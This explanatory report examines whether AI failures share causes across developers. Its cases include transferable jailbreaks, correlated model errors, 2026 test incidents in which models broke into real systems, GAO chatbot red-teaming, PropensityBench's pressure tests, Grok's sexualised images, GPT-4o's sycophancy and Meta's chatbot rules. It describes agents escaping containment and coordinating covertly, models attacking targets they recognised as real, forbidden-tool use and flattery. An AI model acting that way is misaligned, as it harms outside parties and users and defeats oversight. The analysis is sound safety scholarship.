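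An attack that works on one company's model may also work on another's. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues found strings of text that made small open-weight models comply with harmful requests, then tried the same strings on commercial models. At least one string worked for about 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66% of those to Google's PaLM 2 and 47% of those to GPT-4. The researchers suggested that the GPT models were especially vulnerable because one of the small models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may have made the models similar enough to share a weakness. Claude 2 complied with 2% of requests, compared with 48% for Claude 1, so a developer's newer model can resist an attack that still works on its rivals' models. These models are long out of date, and the figures do not apply to current products.

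Developers also share suppliers. A few firms collect human ratings or run safety tests for several developers, so one firm's mistake can affect all its customers, as happened in 2026 with the testing firm Irregular.

Developers also compete for the same customers. Suppose two companies would each prefer to spend three more months on testing if the other did too. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, so both may release early. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They found that the danger can grow as more teams join the race, and that it grows as teams learn more about each other's progress.

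Companies' own policies offer some evidence of competitive pressure. Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic has weakened an earlier promise to pause. These policies show that companies take account of each other, but linking competition to a particular failure is much harder because every large developer is under similar pressure, so there is no company without it to compare them with.

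### Whether models make the same mistakes

Any measure of how far models' mistakes overlap has to allow for accuracy, because two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. One common measure is

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement means that both models pass or both fail. For the earlier pair of models, which each fail on 10 of 100 prompts, the expected agreement is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they fail together on eight prompts, they agree on 96%, and their error consistency is about 0.78. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

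Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, which is consistent with a developer effect. But large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

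*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Part of the overlap may come from the tests, since some of the questions that capable models still miss have wrong answer keys.

Both studies mainly concern knowledge and reasoning, so they don't measure how often safety failures overlap, but they do affect how much to trust AI judges. Goel and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. When judges from three companies agreed in Jia and colleagues' agent test, they may have made the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be.

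Shared mistakes also make it harder for users to protect themselves. Someone who gets dangerous medical advice from one chatbot may get good advice from the next if the two fail independently, but if they share the fault, the second will repeat the bad advice and make the person more confident in it.

Overlapping failures alone don't establish a shared cause. The evidence is strong when the failures coincide in time or in kind, an investigator has identified something the companies have in common, and removing it reduces failures at every company that had it. Evidence from removal is the hardest to get. If failures decline at only one company, that company probably made another change as well. If they decline just as much at companies that never had the common element, the whole industry may have improved.

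### The break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Many such tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Developers often run these tests without some of the safeguards in their public products, because they want to measure the model's full capabilities. That leaves the sealed test network as the main protection for outside systems.

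| Developer | Date of break-in | Model | Who ran the test environment | What went wrong with it | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 11–13 | Several OpenAI models | OpenAI | Agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw | Hugging Face on July 16; OpenAI named its own models on July 21 |
| Anthropic (three organisations) | From April | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Irregular | Live internet access | Anthropic, July 30 |
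| OpenAI (separate case) | May | Reportedly GPT-5.6 Sol | Irregular | Live internet access | OpenAI, by August 5 |
| Meta | May | Reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | Live internet access | Meta, August 5 |
| Google (three companies' systems) | May | A Gemini model | Irregular | The same issue, according to Irregular | Google, in a Bloomberg report of September 18 |

OpenAI appears twice, for different reasons. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) traces the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to OpenAI's own test environment and states that Irregular was not involved. Irregular ran the environments in the other four cases, and Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Irregular confirmed they were all one issue.

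Some details in the table are less certain than others. Constantin dates the Irregular cases to May, although Anthropic's earliest case was in April. The model names for OpenAI's separate case and Meta's case come from press reports. CyberScoop lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models the companies named, while Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, cite a report about Muse Spark 1.1 that relied on unnamed sources.

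Anthropic described its cases in detail in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the machines online. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. When Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated company, it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. In a third, the research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company's application.

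OpenAI also blamed a misconfigured test environment for its separate case. In the passage Willison (2026) quotes, the company says that a fictional target's name matched a real domain, and that its model attacked the real website as if it were part of the exercise. Such a specific coincidence would be hard to explain without the common contractor.

Irregular's open internet connection explains why four companies' models reached real systems at around the same time. Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. Because this would keep even a badly behaved model offline, a period without break-ins would show that the connection mattered, but not that the models had become safer.

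The developers' own checks affected how long the problem lasted and how much damage it did. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden information. Anthropic acknowledges that better checks of the connection, live monitoring of the logs and closer review of the transcripts could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Its earliest case dates from April, but it found the problem only on July 23, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led it to start reviewing 141,006 test runs. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. The public library's own security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour.

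Outsiders know less about monitoring at the other three companies. Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July, and Anthropic says it told Irregular on July 27. If the other companies learned of their cases from Irregular, their own monitoring had missed those cases for about two months. Google's case became public seven weeks after Anthropic's, but late disclosure doesn't prove poor monitoring.

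The contractor's role also can't explain how each model behaved once there were signs that its target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in its written reasoning in all four of its runs but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with better behaviour in more advanced models, but warns that the cases weren't a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different exercise, which could account for the difference.

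Irregular may have the data for a fairer comparison of the developers. If it ran the same exercises on all four developers' models with the same open connection, anyone with its logs could count how often each developer's models attacked real systems and how often they stopped. Neither Irregular nor the developers have published such figures. Anthropic found break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs but doesn't state how many of the 141,006 had a live connection, so the failure rate among runs with a live connection is unknown.

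Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular has also declined to say whether other customers had the same problem. Critics faulted the company's later post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, for omitting the total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. A customer whose models had the same open connection but attacked nobody would be valuable evidence that a developer can affect whether such attacks happen.

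OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face needs to be judged separately. The agents got out by exploiting a flaw, not through a network that a contractor had left open. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI was both the developer and the tester, so it was responsible for containment and monitoring.

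Anthropic points out that in its own cases Claude used an open path, while in this one OpenAI's models broke out of isolation. The difference is real, but Anthropic has an interest in stressing it. Only running the same test on Claude would show whether it would have stayed inside OpenAI's environment.

The five announced cases at four companies had only two causes, a contractor's open connection and an escape from OpenAI's own environment. Not every break-in during a test involved Irregular, however. EDRM describes an incident with the model Kimi that had no link to the firm, and in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

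### Four chatbots and two attack scenarios

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found a weakness in four companies' products but did not identify a common element. Its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, became public on November 18, 2026. Investigators had tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring without telling the companies. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid.

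The tests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience to form plans, then consulted experts and visited sites to check them, and judged them largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported errors, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date on which no event was due.

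Readers can't use these results to rank the companies. GAO withheld which platform produced which plan, and it agreed with Anthropic that the tests included too few trials for statistical significance and didn't support comparisons. Knowing the names would add little, since each platform was tested only once and all four tests ended the same way. But one platform's safeguards might have failed after 20 minutes and another's after 11 hours, which could matter if most would-be attackers give up early.

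Taken together, the tests do support an estimate of how likely the four platforms were to fail. If each had the same chance of failing within 12 hours, four successes in four independent attempts would put that chance above about 47%, at 95% confidence (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). This estimate applies only to testers as skilled and patient as GAO's, using the versions available that spring.

GAO's Kevin Walsh said the results show that the products are "not fully in the control" of the companies operating them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). That fairly describes a shared weakness, but it doesn't establish a shared cause, because the investigators might have used the same approach on every platform or found a different gap in each. GAO withheld its methods for safety reasons. Anthropic asked for enough detail to reproduce the results,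 according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. With that detail, all four companies could check whether the same requests work on every product and whether the same fix helps them all.

The size of the danger is also uncertain. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over ordinary internet searches, and GAO said measuring this was outside its scope. OpenAI later sent the requests that had produced 325 answers to its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. GAO didn't verify this result, and replaying old requests is an easier test than facing an investigator who changes tactics after each refusal.

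### Shared and separate weaknesses in one study

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on the same 979 scenarios and found both shared weaknesses and large differences. Each scenario gave the model a job, a safe tool and a forbidden tool, with instructions explaining what harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so the model had to use the forbidden one or leave the job unfinished.

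Up to twelve messages then increased the pressure on the model, for example by shortening its deadline or threatening to replace it. Each scenario had six versions, one for each kind of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model used the forbidden tool at any point. The researchers also repeated the test with a harmless-sounding name for the forbidden tool, but kept the warning about its effects. The table shows eight of the twelve models.

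| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
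| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

All twelve models broke the rule more often under pressure, and more often still when the tool had a harmless name. When the researchers asked whether using the tool was allowed, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases on average, so ignorance of the rule can't explain the failures.

Some risky behaviours were common in nearly every model, including dominating other AI agents and escaping from a restricted computing environment into the machine that runs it. The escapes resemble what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, although the models in this test only had to choose a tool the researchers had given them. Models differed widely on other behaviours.

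Sehwag and colleagues suggest that developers may not have trained their models to refuse actions such as copying themselves or controlling other agents. This gap would be a shared cause of the failures, but nobody has yet confirmed this explanation by adding such training to several companies' models and repeating the test.

The differences between developers were also large. Google's three models scored between 68.0% and 79.0% under pressure, while OpenAI's four scored between 10.5% and 46.1%. About 71% of the variation among the twelve models lies between developers, compared with about 36% expected by chance. Under a standard test, the probability of this much clustering by chance is just under 5%. This is moderate evidence of a developer effect, but the analysis does not adjust for model size or age. As in the earlier tests, Alibaba's models were far apart, at 22.9% and 75.2%.

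The researchers used models from both Google and OpenAI to write and check the scenarios. Favouritism towards these models is unlikely to explain the ranking, because o3 came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, and both helped write the scenarios.

The differences between models vary with the test conditions. Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash looks as safe as Claude Sonnet 4, but under pressure it fails more than six times as often. When the tool has a harmless name, the gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shrinks from 68.5 points to 44.0 because o3 fails much more often. Some of o3's advantage therefore depended on an obvious warning in the tool's name. All these models predate the agents in the 2026 break-ins, so the scores don't show how the companies' current products compare.

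### Who answers for a shared weakness

A company might use a shared cause as an excuse. The obvious objection is that a common fault may start the trouble, but a company's own decisions still affect how much harm follows. In simple form,

harm = failures per week × weeks until someone stops them × harm per failure

Suppose a contractor's mistake causes two break-ins a week at each of two companies. One company notices after a week and the other after twelve, so the first has 2 break-ins and the second has 24. Both companies have break-ins because of the contractor's mistake, but the second has twelve times as many because its monitoring took longer to catch them. The model's behaviour and the remaining safeguards affect how bad each break-in is.

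The objection is right about responsibility, because a developer chooses its contractors and can check their work before running a powerful model on it. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that preventing internet access during such tests takes "basic control measures". Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". GAO also found in its tests that companies responded differently after suspicious chats. One suspended an investigator's account after testing ended, and two others removed parts of the chat history, although GAO couldn't tell whether those removals were deliberate.

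A company can be responsible for harm without being worse than its peers. If all four developers failed to check Irregular's connection, each deserves criticism, but that failure gives customers no reason to prefer one over another. A comparison has to use something that differed between them, such as how long each took to find the break-ins or whether its models stopped.

Developers have less excuse for a shared failure once its cause is public. In May 2026, a developer could perhaps say that it had trusted a contractor's assurance that the test network was sealed. After the disclosures that summer, every developer knew that such an assurance could be wrong and that the remedy was to check the connection. A company that still doesn't check is choosing not to, even if its rivals don't check either.

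## Tracing a failure to a company's decisions

Investigating a single failure can reveal things that counts and test scores can't, such as who approved a release and what they knew at the time. But almost any failure follows some decision that looks bad in hindsight. Five marks help to distinguish a company-specific cause from bad luck or an industry-wide fault:

- The company made a recorded decision before the failure that made it more likely.
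- Peers' products behaved differently when given the same request.
- The failure stopped when the company changed course.
- Similar failures recurred at the same company.
- No shared cause explains the failure equally well.

None of these is proof by itself. Large companies keep many records, so a search after a failure has a good chance of finding a warning. That warning is stronger evidence if staff rarely give similar warnings before launches that go well. If testers object to 80% of bad launches and 20% of good ones, an objection multiplies the odds of a bad launch by four. If they also object to 70% of good launches, an objection hardly changes the odds.

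Failures may also decline after a company changes course for reasons unrelated to the change, because they tend to make the news at their peak and users may lose interest in a craze whatever the company does. Repeated failures are better evidence of a problem with the company's decisions when they have the same source, since a company with many products will have many unrelated failures. Causes shared with other companies are the hardest to rule out, because analysts can only rule out the ones they have thought of.

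### What Grok allowed and how much it produced

xAI released its image generator, Grok Imagine, in July 2025 and added a "spicy" mode for adult subscribers in August. At the end of the year, X, the social network that merged with xAI in 2025, gave users an "edit image" option that worked on any photo on the site, according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos*. The DeepLearning.AI article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to generate nudity but would put the people in photographs into revealing clothes. That limit depended on how much skin a picture showed, not on whether the person in it had agreed.

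The best-known figure comes from Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake images made with AI). She examined the images that Grok's account posted on X over 24 hours on January 5 and 6, 2026, and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Star's reprint, *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), says that the other top five websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. TechSpot takes 79 to be their combined total. Grok's output was therefore about 85 times that of the five sites together if 79 is the total, or 17 times if it is the average per site.

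The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online abuse, made the largest estimate. It sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between December 29 and January 8, and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the sample count of 12,995 sexualised images, and 101 of these appeared to show children. Scaling up gives

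12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

If the sample was random, the larger number has a sampling error of about 1%. The estimate for children depends on only 101 images, so its 95% interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither figure accounts for mistakes in classifying the images, which could matter more.

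Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted that CCDH also didn't examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some adult-content creators had asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves to promote their work, so it would be wrong to call all 3 million images non-consensual. This caveat doesn't apply to the pictures of children, who can't give meaningful consent.

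Two other groups analysed the images separately. The New York Times (2026) counted only sexualised images of women and called its estimate conservative. In *Grok Unleashed*, written for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined images from a period that began before CCDH's.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share of images | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours, January 5–6 | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | Not given | 6,700 |
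| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | About 8,300 |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | About 11,400 |
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% | Not given |

The definitions and dates differ enough to explain much of the spread. All three hourly rates are in the thousands, so the conclusion that Grok did this on a very large scale doesn't depend on CCDH's method.

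### What xAI knew and how it responded

xAI had dealt with this problem before. In May 2025, an investigative report showed that Grok was answering requests such as "remove her clothes" and posting the results publicly. Digital Camera World reports that Grok then began to refuse similar requests. By December, xAI therefore had both a warning that people would misuse Grok this way and evidence that it could refuse.

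The most detailed official finding is from Canada, where the privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, concluded on June 11, 2026, that X and xAI had broken privacy law by launching the image tool without adequate safeguards. Mondaq's *What The OPC’s Grok Decision Means For Your Organization* reports that xAI completed its privacy assessment only in March 2026, eight months after launching the tool. The commissioner found that even this assessment didn't accurately reflect the risks.

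X's reports to the European Union show a similar gap. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services each year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle.

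Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed safeguards, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. The evidence shows that the company launched the tool without a proper assessment, but not why. Nobody has published a memo in which someone at xAI considers the risk to women or children and accepts it. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that a former engineer alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok. If the case reaches trial, it could produce such a record.

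X first responded on January 4 by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 9, it limited image generation on X to paying users. On January 14 (January 15 in Europe), it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*.

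For *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine Reuters reporters then tested the new limits by sending Grok prompts about people, often saying that the person had not consented. According to Malwarebytes' summary, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round, and in 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was vulnerable or would feel humiliated. In a second round, Grok produced such images for 29 of 43 prompts.

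The share fell from 82% to 67%, but a difference that large would happen by chance at least one time in ten. Even if the drop was real, two-thirds is a very high failure rate for something the company had announced it was stopping. CCDH's estimate ends on January 8, so it can't measure how much the restrictions reduced the total number of images on X.

International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a further investigation in June found explicit images still on the platform. That month, Dufresne said xAI was still breaking the law. BetaKit reports that the company refused his recommendation to suspend the tool until it could prove its safeguards worked, but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits. Dufresne can't impose fines or order changes. Anews' *Groks AI image generation tool violated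 Canadian privacy law* (2026) quotes him as encouraged by the changes xAI had made.

### Whether rivals did the same

Reuters also provides the best comparison with other companies. Its reporters gave identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that all three declined to produce any images and typically warned against non-consensual content. Even a small number of refusals would be enough to distinguish them from Grok. For example, if a product refused 20 out of 20 prompts, and the prompts were independent, its true failure rate would be below about 14%, at 95% confidence.

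But rivals' safeguards can be evaded. WIRED reported in December 2025 that people had used Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into "bikini deepfakes". *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes a Reddit thread, since deleted, where users swapped prompts and techniques. Grok, by contrast, often complied with a plain request that mentioned the lack of consent. Other developers share this failure with xAI, but it was unusually easy to produce with Grok.

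The same evidence rebuts most of X's argument that users were responsible. Users made the requests, and some probably broke the law. But three other companies' products refused such requests, and X later announced technical measures to block the edits. Dufresne complained that the safeguards should have been there "at the outset, not after the fact".

Grok's public posts are easier to count than other chatbots' output, which is a good reason not to compare the 3 million images with a count for any other chatbot. This doesn't affect the Reuters comparison, since the reporters chose the prompts and saw every answer. Counting public posts also misses part of Grok's output. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child abuse imagery, found people had used the separate Grok app to make sexual images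 of children aged 11 to 13.

Public posting also made the harm worse. A stranger could reply to a woman's post and ask Grok to undress her, and her friends and colleagues would see the result there. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told The New York Times (*Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*) that no earlier nudifying tool had such distribution or ease of use. Combining an image editor with a social network was a product decision, and comparing the models alone would not reveal it.

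Not all sexualised fakes on X come from Grok. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem goes much further, and describes a post inviting people to see a neighbour without clothes. Fixing Grok would leave those other images online. X is responsible for moderating them, but they aren't evidence about xAI's model.

Shared technology doesn't explain why Grok's safeguards let through requests that rivals' safeguards blocked. The technology is the closest thing to a shared cause, since image models from several companies can draw a real person in a bikini and all of them need safeguards against that use.

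Regulators have not yet decided whether X broke European or British online safety law. The European Commission opened a case in January 2026 to determine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). Vergnolle describes the case as still under way in December. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, reported in October that it was still deciding whether X had complied with its duties. Ofcom couldn't investigate how the separate Grok app creates illegal images, because British law covers chatbots only partly.

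Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) now focuses on illegal content, after X fixed a flaw in its age checks that was not directly connected to Grok's image editing. British and Irish data protection authorities opened inquiries in February. The Canadian finding is therefore the main official conclusion so far, and it concerns privacy law, not whether xAI was more careless than its peers.

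### Grok's other failures in 2025

xAI explained two other public failures in 2025, neither of which involved images. In May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and said that someone had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish the prompts, prevent unreviewed changes and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

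In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model. The update was live for 16 hours and, according to xAI, brought in old instructions that encouraged Grok to offend people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to copy extremist users.

xAI blamed one failure on a rogue employee and the other on outdated instructions. If both explanations are true, changes twice reached the public without adequate checks, the second time after xAI had promised better controls. That is moderate evidence of a recurring weakness in how xAI releases changes, but outsiders can't fully check the explanations. The image editor was different because xAI deliberately released it as a product. Its closest precedent is the undressing requests of May 2025, which involved the same kind of harm.

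### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI itself described the decision that went wrong with GPT-4o. It finished releasing an update to the model on April 25, 2025. ChatGPT soon became excessively flattering, and users posted conversations in which it praised absurd business plans or congratulated people for stopping their medication. OpenAI published a short explanation on April 29 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

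OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward is the score that a model learns to increase during training. OpenAI believed that the changes looked useful individually but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.6 to 6.3. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.0. The model then learns to flatter, even though only the weighting has changed.

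OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the checks that could stop a release tested for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The admission is fairly reliable evidence because it is against the company's interest, although OpenAI chose which details to publish.

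The journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a less flattering account in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users, but that OpenAI gave more weight to measures such as how many users returned daily, which was higher for this version. In both accounts, OpenAI had a warning and released the update anyway. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, which only the internal messages could settle.

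OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions late on April 27 to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for stopping a release, and to give more weight to testers' impressions even when measured results look good. It also planned to let some users try updates early and to announce even small changes.

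The quick repair is good evidence that the update caused the sudden increase in flattery. But restoring the previous version didn't make GPT-4o safe. GPT-4o later did badly in the tests with delusional users, unlike GPT-5.2. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to keep offering a model whose flattery some users liked.

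The evidence against a purely company-specific cause is stronger here than in Grok's case. Training on human preferences was already a likely source of flattery in several companies' models, and any company that gave user ratings too much weight could have made the same mistake. OpenAI itself added to the pressure toward flattery without testing for it, and released the update despite its testers' doubts. The faulty version was public for only about three days, so outsiders had little time to compare it with rival models.

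Later lawsuits make broader claims, some about different decisions. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged him and that the company rushed its safety testing in May 2024 to release the model before a Google announcement. In an amended complaint, they also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules on conversations about suicide in 2024 and again in February 2025.

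Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the faulty update, so it can't have contributed to his death. His family's case depends on the earlier decisions. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke the company's terms of use. In November 2025, seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic. If a court accepted these claims, its finding would show that the problem dated from the model's original release. OpenAI's posts about the April update neither confirm nor refute the claims.

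### Meta's chatbot rules for minors

An internal document records Meta's decision. Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters in August 2025 on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which runs to more than 200 pages and set out what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviour. It allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and gave examples of acceptable remarks about a child's attractiveness, but it forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

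Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Horwitz asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. It is hard to reconcile calling the examples erroneous with the approvals, because reviewers would normally take great care with this subject, even if they might miss a stray example elsewhere in a document of that length. The document doesn't show how often chatbots had such conversations with real children.

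In April 2025, Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with test accounts registered to minors. He also reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pushed for looser limits. Meta called the tests manufactured and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to users under 18 over 30 days.

If such answers were spread evenly at that rate of 0.02% of responses, a teenager who received 1,000 responses would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰). But they probably cluster in a few conversations, so fewer teenagers would see any, and those who did would see many. Meta didn't publish the data needed to calculate how many children were affected, and other companies haven't published a figure defined the same way.

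New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that it exposed children to sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram and misled the public about safety. In January 2026, the court unsealed messages from early 2024 in which Meta's child-safety staff objected to romantic chatbots that could involve minors. The state alleges that Mark Zuckerberg rejected their advice and declined to impose reasonable safeguards.

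Meta says the state selected the messages to give a false impression. According to Stone, they show Zuckerberg ordering that younger users be denied access to explicit chatbots and that adults be prevented from creating romantic chatbots that posed as minors. Both sides could be partly right, because a ban on explicit conversations can still allow romantic ones. The state chose the messages to win a case, so they are better evidence that staff gave warnings than of everything Zuckerberg considered.

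On March 24, 2026, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. The jury found that Meta had made misleading statements and had unfairly exploited children's vulnerability and inexperience. The case was about Meta's social media platforms, not its chatbot rules, and before the trial Meta had asked the judge to exclude evidence about its AI chatbots. Meta said it would appeal.

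The size of the penalty can also mislead. New Mexico's law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so a $375 million penalty requires at least 75,000 violations. The amount was calculated from the number of violations and doesn't estimate the harm done by chatbots. The verdict concerned a different kind of product, so it doesn't prove that Meta's AI is unsafe.

In August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm and eating disorders with them. In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. The suspension should stop those conversations for accounts that Meta recognises as belonging to teenagers. It wouldn't help a child who had given a false age, and it doesn't show that the characters became safer.

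It is harder to tell whether Meta was worse than its rivals. Common Sense Media had already judged three other companies' companion apps unsafe for minors, and in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. Companies that sell companionship benefit when users keep talking, which could be a shared cause of these problems. But Meta could have responded to that incentive without approving written rules that allowed sensual conversations with children.

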